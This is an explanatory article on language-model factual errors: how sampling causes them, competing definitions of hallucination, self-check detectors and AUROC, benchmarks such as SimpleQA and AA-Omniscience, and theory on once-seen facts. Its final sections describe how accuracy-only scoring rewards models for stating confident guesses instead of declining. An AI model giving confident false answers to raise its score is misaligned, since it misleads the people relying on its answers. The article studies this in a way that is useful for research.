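# Why language models state false facts, and how well self-checking catches them

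## What is a factual error in a language model, and what is a self-check?

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large collection of text to predict how a piece of text continues. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. They answer questions about history, medicine or law, and some of what they state is false. A factual error is a fluent statement by a model that is false about the world. Researchers usually call these errors hallucinations.

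In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of the first author, Adam Tauman Kalai, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which are wrong because his birthday is in autumn.

If a model gives three different dates for Kalai's birthday, at least two must be wrong, and a reader can tell this without knowing the real date. A self-check likewise tests a model's answer without consulting an outside source, using only the model's own outputs or its judgement of them. Some self-checks compare several answers to the same question, and others ask the model whether its answer is true. How many errors a self-check can catch depends on where the errors come from, because a guess tends to change from one attempt to the next, while a falsehood learned in training may come back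 every time.

### How a model writes an answer

A model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it takes all the text so far, computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. The software then picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), gives an example with the opening "So long and thanks for" and a toy vocabulary of four words. The model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08.

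The simplest way to pick is to take the most probable token, here "all". Doing so at every step produces the greedy answer. Sampling draws the token at random according to the probabilities, so "all" comes up in about 44 draws out of 100 and "that" in about 8. A setting called temperature, written τ, controls how adventurous the draw is. The software divides each score u by τ before converting the scores into probabilities:

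probability of token i = exp(uᵢ/τ) ÷ Σⱼ exp(uⱼ/τ)

For the four words, Jurafsky and Martin's figures come out like this:

| Next word | Score | τ = 0.1 | τ = 0.5 | τ = 1 | τ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| all | 1.2 | 0.95 | 0.59 | 0.44 | 0.27 |
| the | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.26 |
| your | 0.1 | 0 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.24 |
| that | −0.5 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.23 |

A low temperature comes close to the greedy choice, and a very high one makes all four words about equally likely. Greedy text tends to be generic and repetitive, so chatbots normally sample. Sampling is the main reason the same question can get different answers. Each token also becomes part of the input for the next step, so one unusual draw early in the answer can change the rest of it.

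Experiments on self-checks use both high and low temperatures. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025), a re-evaluation of hallucination detection methods, sampled ten answers per question at temperature 1.0 to measure how much the model's answers varied. It sampled one more at 0.1 to stand for the model's best answer, and marked only that one right or wrong.

Even greedy answers can vary in practice. Engineers at the AI company Thinking Machines sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature 0 (greedy) and got 80 different texts (*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, 2025). All 1,000 answers matched for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". The answers varied because computers round when they add, so the order of the additions affects the last digits of a score. On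 a shared server, that order changes with the number of requests the machine is handling at once. When the engineers kept the order constant, all 1,000 texts were identical.

Queens is part of New York City, so both versions of Feynman's birthplace are true. Different wording is therefore weak evidence of an error, and a useful self-check has to compare meanings. Many checks do this with an entailment model, which classifies one text as implying another, contradicting it or being neutral towards it. "Born in Queens" implies "born in New York City", but not vice versa. Two different birthdays for the same person contradict each other. SelfCheckGPT and semantic entropy, two methods for comparing sampled answers, can both use such a model.

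### False about the world, or unfaithful to a document

*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces the word "hallucination" to machine translation, where it meant a translation unrelated to the source text, and then to summarisation, where it meant a summary with content that the source did not support. Both uses concerned faithfulness, which is agreement with a document the user supplies rather than with the world. In one of the paper's examples, an article reports that a company's revenue of $2.1 billion fell short of analysts' expectations, but the summary says the company exceeded them. A reader needs only the article to catch the mistake, so it doesn't matter that the company is invented.

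A true answer can be unfaithful to the passage the model was given. Suppose the passage reads "Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street in London", the user asks where Holmes lives, and the model replies that Holmes is a fictional character with no real address. Liu and colleagues note that a researcher who works on summaries might well call this a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while one who works on general-knowledge questions might not, because it is true. They propose that every test should state what counts as the truth, which part of it the model has access to, and which source takes priority when two conflict. If the real world is the standard and the user supplies no document, a hallucination in their sense is a factual error.

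*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from Meta, defines hallucination differently, as output that is inconsistent with the model's training data or with its input. Suppose someone asks a model in late 2024 about the latest Summer Olympics. Its training data ends in September 2023, and it names the Tokyo games of 2021. The answer is a factual error, because Paris had hosted the games since, but it matches what the model learned, so *HalluLens* does not count it as a hallucination. The paper also gives the opposite case, in which a document places the 2024 games on Mars, the user asks what the document states, and the model answers "Paris". That answer is true but inconsistent with the input, so it counts as a hallucination.

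Their distinction makes sense because the remedies differ. Declining to answer avoids a hallucination without adding any information to the model, whereas fixing an outdated answer requires new information. For someone who wants a correct answer, though, an outdated answer is just as wrong as a hallucinated one. It can also be hard for a self-check to catch, because the model may contain no sign that the old fact is doubtful.

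Longer answers usually mix true and false statements, so researchers split them into atomic claims, single statements that a checker can judge one at a time. Liu and colleagues give the example of an answer that says Haruki Murakami won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature for novels about alienation and surrealism. The answer is right about the subject of his novels but wrong about the prize, which Jon Fosse won. Liu and colleagues define a whole answer as a hallucination if it contains even one false claim.

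The splitting has to preserve any hedges, because "X is true" and "X is likely true" are different claims. Marking the second as if it were the first would judge the model on a claim it didn't make.

### Does a hallucination have to sound confident?

The definition is also most disputed for hedged answers. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, argue that only a confidently stated falsehood should be called a hallucination, because readers get a warning to check the date from "I'm not sure, but maybe 1912" but not from "1912" alone. They count a response as confident if it does not explicitly express uncertainty.

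Few papers follow this rule. Kim and colleagues audited 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title from five major conferences and found that 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. They also surveyed 24 of the first authors. Of these, 23 thought that researchers should distinguish hallucination from uncertainty, and 4 reported having done so in their own work. A published hallucination rate may therefore include wrong guesses that came with a warning. (Some researchers would rather speak of "confabulation", but they do not agree on which errors that word covers.)

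Abstention means declining to answer or saying "I don't know." Kim and colleagues class both abstention and hedged guesses as expressed uncertainty. It helps to separate them when counting a model's false statements, because only a hedged guess, such as "maybe 1912", gives an answer that can be wrong.

Confidence can also be a number. A checker can calculate it from the probabilities of the tokens in the answer or ask the model for a percentage. Calibration is how closely this confidence matches how often the model is right. If a well-calibrated model gives 100 answers with 70% confidence each, about 70 are correct.

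A model's confident wording may not match its numerical confidence, and self-checks can use this mismatch. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates for Kalai's birthday, each without a hedge, so all three were confident errors by Kim and colleagues' definition. The differences between the dates show that the model had little information about the correct one.

### What a checker can see

Some checkers have only the text of the answers. They can ask the question again and compare the answers, or ask the model to rate what it wrote. Others also have the probability the model gave each token. One simple check using these probabilities averages their logarithms over the answer and treats a low average as a warning of a possible error.

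The fullest access includes the model's hidden states, the numbers it computes internally as it processes and generates text. Researchers can train a probe, a small classifier that predicts from these hidden states whether an answer is true. To do this, they normally have to run the model on their own machines, which is possible only if its developer has published the weights. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) notes that many mainstream models are available only through restricted online interfaces that provide neither the token scores nor the hidden states.

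A survey by Kang, Bakman and colleagues (2025), *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, calls these levels of access black-box, gray-box and white-box. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026) and *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models* (2025) use the labels differently, classing methods that read token probabilities as white-box. Kang and colleagues also list as black-box a method that reads the probability the model assigns to the word "True", although that is, strictly speaking, more than text. When comparing studies, it is safer to look at what the checker reads than to rely on these labels.

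### Self-checking and looking the answer up

An alternative to self-checking is a retrieval-based checker, which searches the web or a database for documents and compares the model's claim with them. Alansari and Luqman (2025) judge in their survey, *Large Language Models Hallucination*, that this works well for factual errors but depends heavily on the quality of the documents.

If a model names Jeddah as the capital of Saudi Arabia, an encyclopedia shows that the answer is wrong, since the capital is Riyadh. A self-check can only look for signs that the model doubts its answer, such as answering "Riyadh" on other attempts, having assigned "Jeddah" a low probability, or retracting the answer when asked. The checker infers from these signs that the answer is probably wrong. When the model is wrong but shows no doubt, the checker has little to infer from, and Alansari and Luqman note that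 checks based on uncertainty often fail in this situation.

The boundary is a little blurred. An entailment model is a second program, but it compares two texts and does not supply the missing fact. A probe is harder to classify because researchers commonly train it on statements already marked true or false. This training uses outside knowledge, even though the finished probe doesn't look anything up. Usage also varies. Kang and colleagues reserve "self-checking" for methods that ask the model about its own answer, and call the comparison of several answers "output consistency".

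### How researchers score a detector

A detector is any method that scores how likely an answer is to be false, whether or not it looks things up. Researchers test detectors on questions with known answers, so testing requires outside knowledge even when the detector does not. The usual measure is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that the detector gives a randomly chosen wrong answer a higher score than a randomly chosen right one.

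Suppose a model answers five questions about capital cities. It correctly answers Paris for France, Ottawa for Canada and Ankara for Turkey, but wrongly answers Sydney for Australia and Almaty for Kazakhstan. The detector assigns the risk scores shown in brackets, and each cell shows whether the detector put that pair in the correct order.

| | Paris (0.1) | Ottawa (0.3) | Ankara (0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
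| **Sydney, wrong (0.4)** | correct | correct | incorrect |
| **Almaty, wrong (0.9)** | correct | correct | correct |

Two wrong and three right answers make six pairs of one wrong and one right answer. The detector orders five of them correctly, so its AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A tie would count as half a correct pair. Random scores give 0.5 on average, and a perfect ordering gives 1. Some papers, such as *LoRU* (2026), report AUROC multiplied by 100, so this score would appear as 83.

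AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Halving every score would leave it at 0.83, although the scores could hardly be well calibrated both before and after the change. AUROC also doesn't determine which threshold to use for flagging answers. Flagging every answer that scores 0.4 or higher would catch both wrong answers, but it would also flag Ankara, which is correct. Raising the threshold to 0.6 would avoid that false alarm but miss Sydney, which is wrong.

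The measure can be used to compare a self-check with a search-based checker on the same questions. Kang and colleagues ran both on 1,000 items from TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions. On answers from Llama-3 8B, a small open model from Meta, a checker that used Google search reached an AUROC of 0.672, and semantic entropy, the self-check, reached 0.799. With OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, the figures were 0.779 and 0.813. The test covered only one search-based checker, one set of questions and two older models, so it does not show that self-checks are better in general. It does show that access to a source does not guarantee better detection, since the checker still has to find the right page and read it correctly.

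## How often do language models state false facts?

How often a language model states false facts depends on what people ask it. Researchers estimate the rate by asking many models the same set of questions with known answers. They also have to decide how to count questions that a model declines to answer, and that decision can change which of two models looks more reliable.

### SimpleQA

OpenAI released SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, in October 2024. The questions include who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010 (Michio Sugeno) and on which American television station the Canadian reality series *To Serve and Protect* debuted (KVOS-TV). According to *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024), human annotators wrote the questions, and each question needed a single answer that would not change over time and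 a web page to support it. For example, an annotator asking where Barack and Michelle Obama met had to specify the city or the company, because "Chicago" and the name of a law firm would otherwise both be right.

SimpleQA's annotators also looked at four answers to each question from OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4, and kept the question only if at least one was wrong. A second annotator then answered it without seeing the first one's answer. The researchers kept the question only if the two annotators' answers agreed and their sources came from at least two different websites. Because SimpleQA includes only questions that a model got wrong at least once, a score on it does not estimate how often a chatbot is wrong in everyday use.

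As a final check, a third annotator answered 1,000 of the questions, and an automatic grader marked 56 of the answers wrong. Wei and colleagues reviewed all 56 and found that the grader had made a mistake in 15 cases and that the annotator had given an incomplete answer or misread a source in 13. They traced the other 28 to faults in the questions, such as one that asked for the distance between two cities without specifying by road or by air. They therefore estimated that about 3% of the questions were faulty.

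A ChatGPT model compares each answer with the reference answer and grades it as correct, incorrect or not attempted. A wrong claim counts as incorrect even when it is hedged. For example, one question asks which Dutch player scored in open play against Argentina at the 2022 World Cup, and the answer is Wout Weghorst. A reply that names Weghorst but adds that van Dijk may have scored too is graded incorrect, even if it includes the words "I am not totally sure". Some SimpleQA errors are therefore not hallucinations as Kim and colleagues define them, because they came with a warning that the answer might be wrong.

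These are the results for four of the models, in percent:

| Model | Correct | Not attempted | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.2 | 1.0 | 60.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28.9 | 35.0 | 36.1 |
| OpenAI o1-preview | 42.7 | 9.2 | 48.1 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 5.1 | 75.3 | 19.6 |

GPT-4o tried almost every question, while Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined about a third. For every 100 questions, GPT-4o gave about 9 more correct answers than Claude and about 25 more wrong ones. GPT-4o ranks higher if only correct answers count. Wei and colleagues also suggest a score that gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for declining and −p for a wrong answer, where p is a penalty chosen to suit the use. With p = 1, GPT-4o scores −22.6 and Claude −7.2, so Claude ranks higher. Claude 3 Haiku has the fewest errors in the table, but it answered only one question in twenty correctly.

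In a second experiment, Wei and colleagues asked models each question 100 times at temperature 1. They grouped answers with matching text and took the most frequent answer to each question. In every model they tested, answers that came up more often were more likely to be correct. For o1-preview, frequency and accuracy were roughly equal, so an answer the model gave 80 times out of 100 had about an 80% chance of being correct.

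This supports self-checks that compare sampled answers, because answers that agree are more likely to be true. However, about one in five of those answers would still be wrong. Asking the models to state their confidence as a percentage worked less well. Accuracy rose with the stated percentage, but the percentages were consistently too high.

### What a "hallucination rate" measures

SimpleQA's questions and answers are public, so developers of later models may have trained on them, deliberately or not. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and compares AI models, keeps most of the questions in its AA-Omniscience test private. When it launched the test, Artificial Analysis (2025) argued that tests with no penalty for wrong answers encourage models to guess. The current version has 3,000 questions on business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and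 science and mathematics. Each model gets every question once, without web search or other tools, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*.

The most widely quoted result is the "hallucination rate". Artificial Analysis defines it in its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page as the share of wrong answers among all the questions that the model did not answer correctly:

hallucination rate = wrong ÷ (wrong + partly right + declined)

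Suppose a model gets 100 questions, answers 60 correctly, answers 20 wrongly and declines 20. Its wrong answers make up 20% of all its responses. Its hallucination rate is 50%, because it gave wrong answers to 20 of the 40 questions it didn't answer correctly. *HalluLens*, the Meta benchmark, instead divides by the 80 questions the model attempted, which gives 25%.

The AA-Omniscience rate is best read as a measure of what a model does when it lacks the right answer, so it can be very high even for a model that is rarely wrong. A model that answered 99 of 100 questions correctly and guessed wrongly on the other would have a rate of 100%. The same formula applied to the SimpleQA results would give GPT-4o a rate of 98% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 51%.

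Artificial Analysis also publishes a net score, which is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. This is Wei and colleagues' penalty score with p = 1. A reader who knows the net score and either the accuracy or the hallucination rate can work out the rest.

### The leading models in late 2026

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) reports that, at its launch in November 2025, all but three of the models tested gave more wrong answers than right ones. xAI's Grok 4 and OpenAI's GPT-5 had the highest accuracy, at 39%. Their hallucination rates, the share of the remaining questions that they answered wrongly, were 64% and 81% respectively. GPT-5 therefore gave about 49 wrong answers per 100 questions.

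A year later, the best models answer far more questions correctly. The table gives percentages for four of them on version 1.1 of the test. The numbers marked ≈ are calculated from figures that Artificial Analysis published, so they may be off by about a point, and the rate for Fable 5.2 may be off by several.

| Model (effort setting) | Correct | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Hallucination rate |
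|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | 79 | ≈12 | ≈9 | ≈57 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | ≈65 | ≈17 | ≈17 | 50 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 58 | ≈5 | ≈37 | 11 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | ≈48 | ≈2 | ≈50 | 4 |

The figures for Opus 5.5, Carbon and Argon come from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), and those for Fable 5.2 from the company's current leaderboard. Fable 5.2 has a higher hallucination rate than Opus 5.5 but makes fewer false statements, because it answers more questions correctly. It guesses slightly more often on the remaining questions, but there are fewer of them.

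OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had a rate of 59% at its maximum effort setting, compared with 55% for the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Only Fable 5.2 was more accurate than Astra, which puts Astra's accuracy between 65% and 79%. Astra therefore gave about 12 to 21 wrong answers per 100 questions.

Google's two models behave very differently from the others. Argon declines or only partly answers about half the questions and is wrong on about one in fifty. Whether that is better than Fable 5.2's behaviour depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Fable gives 21 more correct answers per 100 questions than Carbon at high effort, but also about 7 more wrong ones. Carbon is better only if a wrong answer does at least roughly three times as much harm as a correct answer does good, which may well be true for a drug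 dose but probably isn't for a pub quiz.

The differences also matter for anyone building a self-check, because false alarms are a bigger problem when wrong answers are rare. About one in five of Opus 5.5's answers is wrong, compared with about one in 25 of Argon's. A detector that wrongly flagged even 10% of Argon's correct answers would therefore flag more correct answers than wrong ones.

These results don't measure how often the models are wrong in ordinary conversation. The questions are difficult and specialised, and the models had to answer from memory, whereas many chatbots can search the web.

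### Why published figures for the same model differ

Artificial Analysis published a hallucination rate of 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon on 28 October 2026. Two weeks later, Voss (2026) reported a rate of 4.2% in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* and dated that figure to an update of the test on 7 November.

The difference is more likely to come from the effort setting, which controls how much a model reasons before it answers, than from a change in the questions, since both figures are for version 1.1. The 11% is for Carbon at high effort. The Artificial Analysis leaderboard lists Carbon at medium effort at 4%, the lowest rate of any model. Voss doesn't mention an effort setting, but the 4.2% is very probably the medium-effort result. Artificial Analysis has not explained the difference.

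A model's measured hallucination rate can also depend on the version of the test. In September, on the older version, Argon had a hallucination rate of 15% and an accuracy of 50% (Artificial Analysis, *Gemini 4 Argon*, 2026). On version 1.1, its hallucination rate was 4%. For that version, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed questions that were public or too easy, added new ones, and corrected some that were ambiguous or wrong. Most models then did slightly worse, and net scores fell by 2 points on average, but Argon's rose from 42 to 46. The hallucination rate of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra hardly changed, from 51% to 50%. It is not clear why Argon's rate changed so much, and comparing its September figure with another model's November figure would be misleading.

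Developers' own figures are even harder to compare. OpenAI's launch-day announcement for GPT-6 Astra first gave a hallucination rate of 4.2%. Fortune (2026) found from archived copies of the page that OpenAI changed this to 2% within about three hours. The figure for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also fell, from 12.2% to 9.4%. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers would be its "best estimate of available model performance". Artificial Analysis measured a rate of about 50% for GPT-6 Astra that same autumn. The two companies must have measured different things, so readers need to know how each defined hallucination and which questions it used to interpret its figure.

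### Scoring long answers claim by claim

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) proposed *FActScore*, a way to score long answers that mix true and false claims. They asked models to write biographies. They then split each biography into atomic claims and checked every claim against Wikipedia. The score is the percentage of claims that Wikipedia supports. When human annotators did the checking, the version of ChatGPT available at the time scored 58%.

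The percentage of supported claims is a measure of precision, and a model can raise it by writing less. One safe sentence about where a person was born could score 100%. Jerry Wei, Chengrun Yang and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) tried to correct for this in *Long-form factuality in large language models*. They built LongFact, a set of 2,280 prompts on 38 topics that call for long answers, and a checker called SAFE, which works in four steps:

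1. A language model splits the answer into individual claims.
2. It rewrites each claim so that it makes sense alone, for example by replacing "he" with a name.
3. It discards claims that have no bearing on the question.
4. For each remaining claim, it sends several queries to Google Search and decides whether the results support the claim.

The final score combines precision with a kind of recall, which compares the number of supported claims with a number K that stands for how many facts a reader wants. If S is the number of supported claims and N the number of unsupported ones, then:

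precision = S ÷ (S + N)

recall = S ÷ K, or 1 if S is larger than K

score = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

When K = 64, an answer with 50 supported and 10 unsupported claims has a precision of 83% and a recall of 78%, for a score of 81%. An answer with 5 supported claims and no unsupported ones has a precision of 100% but a recall of only 8%, for a score of 14%. A reader who cares only about avoiding false statements would prefer the second answer, so this score suits people who want a full account of a subject.

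SAFE agreed with human annotators on 72% of about 16,000 claims. The researchers examined 100 of the disagreements themselves and sided with SAFE in 76 of them. This suggests that SAFE was at least as reliable as the annotators, who were crowd workers, and that many of the human labels were wrong. FActScore and SAFE share two weaknesses. A true claim counts against the model if the checker finds no page that supports it, and a biography that mixes up two people with the same name may pass because each claim is true of one of them.

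*HalluLens* adds a test in which software makes up names of animals, plants, medicines or businesses and asks the model about them. The model should say that it doesn't know the name, because nothing by that name exists. The software can also write new questions from Wikipedia for each round of testing, which makes it harder for a developer to train a model on the answers.

Google DeepMind's FACTS suite, from December 2025, has four parts, which test what a model remembers, what it can find with a search tool, what it can say about an image, and whether a long answer stays faithful to a document the user supplies. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest average at launch, 68.8%. Only the memory part comes close to what SimpleQA and AA-Omniscience measure, and the document part measures faithfulness rather than factual error, so it is hard to infer from a model's average how often it states false facts.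 HalluHard, a benchmark from 2026, tests conversations with several turns.

### Public chatbots, asked every day

Artificial Analysis puts each question to a model once, so its results can't show whether the model would give the same answer the next day. Full Fact, a fact-checking charity in the United Kingdom, tested this by asking several leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. For its first report, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, its staff marked by hand the answers to 22 questions, which ranged from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. They judged whether each answer was accurate, up to date, open about its sources and uncertainty, fair on civic matters, and consistent from day to day and across different wordings.

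The chatbots answered many of the questions reliably, and none repeated the central falsehoods about the more sensitive civic topics. But in a few cases a chatbot clearly gave inconsistent answers, and one model stopped giving a coherent answer at all. Depending on the day, a person could get a false answer that a second attempt would have corrected.

Other errors did not depend on the day. Some chatbots gave an old policy or figure as if it were current. Several gave one answer for the whole UK on subjects where England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland have different rules. Asking again is unlikely to expose these errors. The report used only 22 questions, so it can show what kinds of error occur but can't give a reliable rate for any of them.

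*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested models on 544 easy prompts, grouped into families of four related ones. The five best models got 96% to 98% of the prompts right on a single try, but the average fell to 85.8% when a model had to get a whole family right. Much of this drop is arithmetic, since four independent tries with a 97% chance each will all succeed only about 89% of the time. The prompts test reasoning and perception more than memory for facts, and 73% of the wrong answers involved reading an image. Even so, a user who asks many questions will encounter errors, even if the model rarely gets any single question wrong.

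Full Fact also asked chatbots about fake images and false claims that were already spreading online, including some about wars and the royal family. In August, Full Fact (2026) reported that several chatbots repeated misinformation, both before and after the charity had published its own articles on the claims. People are likely to ask such questions, but a chatbot's failure rate on them would be a poor guide to its accuracy elsewhere, because Full Fact chose subjects on which false information was already common.

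## Why does training lead models to guess?

Developers train a chatbot's model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. In post-training, developers adjust this base model so that it follows instructions and answers questions well. Kalai and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that both stages contribute to factual errors. Pretraining produces a model that fills gaps in its knowledge with plausible guesses. Post-training doesn't remove the guessing, because a guess has a higher expected score than "I don't know" on the tests developers use to compare models.

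*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature* in April 2026, makes the argument and adds an experiment.

### Writing a true sentence and recognising one

Models repeat some of the falsehoods in their training text. Kalai and colleagues show that a base model would make errors even if every statement in that text were true.

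Their proof compares writing with a sorting task they call "Is-It-Valid". Take a set of plausible texts, such as every sentence of the form "X was born on 3 July", and divide it into valid texts and errors. The sorting task presents one text at a time. Half come from the training text and are therefore valid, and half are errors picked at random. Any language model can do the sorting, because it gives every text a probability. If that probability is higher than 1 divided by the number of possible errors, the text counts as valid, and otherwise as an error. The model's error rate in writing then has a lower limit:

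err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V| ÷ |E| − δ

- err is the share of the texts the model writes that are errors.
- err_iiv is the share of texts it puts in the wrong group in the sorting task.
- |V| is the number of valid texts, and |E| is the number of possible errors.
- δ (delta) is a measure of miscalibration. Take all the texts that the model rates above the cut-off. δ is the difference between how often the model writes one of them and how often one of them occurs in the kind of text it learned from.

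The factor of 2 comes from the two kinds of sorting mistake. In one kind, an error has a probability above the cut-off, so the model wrongly sorts it as valid. That error makes up 1/(2|E|) of the sorting task, but the model writes it with a probability of more than 1/|E|, which is over twice as much.

The other kind of mistake is a valid text below the cut-off. If δ is small, the model must write texts from below the cut-off about as often as they occur in real text. Only a few of those texts are valid, and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so their total probability is at most |V|/|E|. Everything else the model writes from below the cut-off must be an error.

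For example, suppose a person's birthday never appeared in training, and the model spreads its probability evenly over 365 days. One date is valid and 364 are errors, so the cut-off is 1/364. Each date has a probability of 1/365, just below the cut-off, so the model sorts them all as errors. It is wrong only about the true date, but that date makes up half of the sorting task, so err_iiv is 0.5. No date is above the cut-off, so δ is 0. The bound therefore gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.73%. The true rate is 364/365, which also rounds to 99.73%.

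The bound is useful only if δ is small. Pretraining tends to make it small, because it penalises the model for giving a low probability to text that occurs. If the texts above the cut-off had too much or too little probability in total, scaling all their probabilities down or up would reduce the penalty, and training would normally find that improvement. OpenAI's measurements fit this. On multiple-choice questions, GPT-4's confidence matched its accuracy well after pretraining and less well after reinforcement learning, a form of post-training that trains the model to produce answers that score highly.

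### Facts seen only once

Models rarely get a capital city wrong, because capitals appear many times in the training text. An ordinary person's birthday may appear once, in an obituary, or never. Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, quantified this difference with a method that goes back to Alan Turing. The method uses the fraction of the current batch of data that occurs exactly once to estimate how much of the next batch will be new.

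Suppose a training set contains 1,000 mentions of people's birthdays, and 200 people have their birthday mentioned only once. About 20% of further mentions will then concern someone new, and a calibrated base model will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. In this argument, the errors come from birthdays the model has never seen. The model may have memorised the birthdays it saw once, which are used only to estimate how common unseen ones are.

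Kalai and Vempala considered a model that writes without any question to answer, and their training text contained no admissions of ignorance. Their example of an arbitrary fact is that a certain Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday. The 2025 paper extends the result to questions, and to training text that sometimes says "I don't know". With a probability of at least 99%,

err ≥ sr − 2 ÷ |E| − (35 + 6 ln N) ÷ √N − δ

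Here sr is the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once, N is the number of training examples, and |E| is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, which is 364 for birthdays. If sr is 20%, δ is 0 and there are a billion examples, the minimum error rate is about 19%. With a million examples it is about 8%, because the third term subtracts 12 percentage points. Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated learning method whose error rate is close to sr, so the minimum can't be much higher than sr in general.

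The theorem assumes that each correct answer is random and unrelated to the answers to other questions. This is nearly true of birthdays but less true of a person's native language, which a model can often infer from the name and place of birth. Kalai and Vempala's earlier theorem needs a similar assumption, that no unseen fact is much more likely than the rest. *Innovation* (2026), a mathematical paper on the same question, notes that without this assumption their bound weakens as the training text grows, until it guarantees nothing. This limits what the proof covers but doesn't show that more text would remove the errors, and *Innovation* strengthens the result that some errors must occur.

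According to Kalai and colleagues, experiments by Miranda Muqing Miao and Michael Kearns largely confirmed the link between once-seen facts, calibration and errors. False references to books and articles fit this link less well. Authors and publishers mention their works in many places, so few references should be once-seen facts, yet models have been notorious for inventing them.

Kalai and colleagues suggest that the model causes the errors here, because a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. To prove that a poor model produces errors, they use the example of an older kind of program that predicts each word from the previous two. It should complete "She lost it and was completely out of" with "her mind", and the same sentence starting with "He" with "his mind". Since the previous two words are "out of" in both cases, the program makes the same prediction for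 both and must be wrong at least half the time. This second cause makes the theory harder to test. A high error rate on facts that appear many times doesn't contradict it, since the share of facts seen only once sets only a minimum error rate.

### Are errors unavoidable?

The minimum applies only to a model with a small δ, and post-training can make δ large. If the training text always answers birthday questions with a date, and developers then train the model to reply "I don't know" every time, the model makes no errors. Its δ is 1, because it always writes something that the text never contains, and the bound falls below zero. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a program that has a calculator and a fixed list of questions and answers, and never states a falsehood because it says "I don't know" to everything else. Kalai and Vempala likewise warn against reading their result as proof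 that hallucination is inevitable.

In these theorems, calibration means matching the training text. A model that no longer matches it can still be calibrated in the more usual sense, where its confidence matches its accuracy. Finished chatbots can also decline to answer many questions, as Gemini 4 Argon did on AA-Omniscience.

In *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025) claim to prove that hallucination is inevitable for every model. Their main proof numbers all the models and all the questions, then defines the correct answer to each question as something other than the answer given by the model with the same number. Every model therefore gets at least one question wrong. This shows that correct answers can be chosen so that every model fails, but not that the correct answers in the real world are like that.

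They also claim that each model fails on infinitely many questions. Their printed proof shows only one failure per model, because it pairs question k with model number k mod (k + 1), which is always k. A different numbering would fix the proof.

Another of their proofs uses the halting problem, the task of deciding whether any given computer program will eventually stop. Turing showed that no method can do this for all programs, so a model that has to answer yes or no will be wrong infinitely often. It can avoid these errors if it is allowed to say "I don't know". Mohsin and colleagues reply that refusing reveals that the model is incomplete. That is true, but a model can be incomplete without stating anything false. They also point out that a model of finite size can't store an unlimited number of arbitrary facts. Together, these arguments make a strong case that no model can answer every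 question correctly, but they don't establish that a model has to give a false answer when it could decline.

### Why tests reward guessing

Even if post-training can teach a model to decline, many models still guess. Kalai and colleagues blame the way tests are scored. Most tests give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". If a model's answer has a probability q of being right, answering earns q points on average and declining earns none, so even a wild guess raises the expected score. On 365 questions about birthdays it doesn't know, a model that picks dates at random will score about 1 point and state about 364 falsehoods, yet it will rank above a model that declines every question and scores 0.

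Kalai and colleagues checked ten widely used tests, including GPQA (science questions), SWE-bench (software repairs) and Humanity's Last Exam. Nine of them mark each item as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade chat answers from 1 to 10, but an answer with factual errors may still get a higher grade than an admission of ignorance. Kalai and colleagues conclude that adding more hallucination tests won't help much as long as the tests whose scores developers advertise reward guessing.

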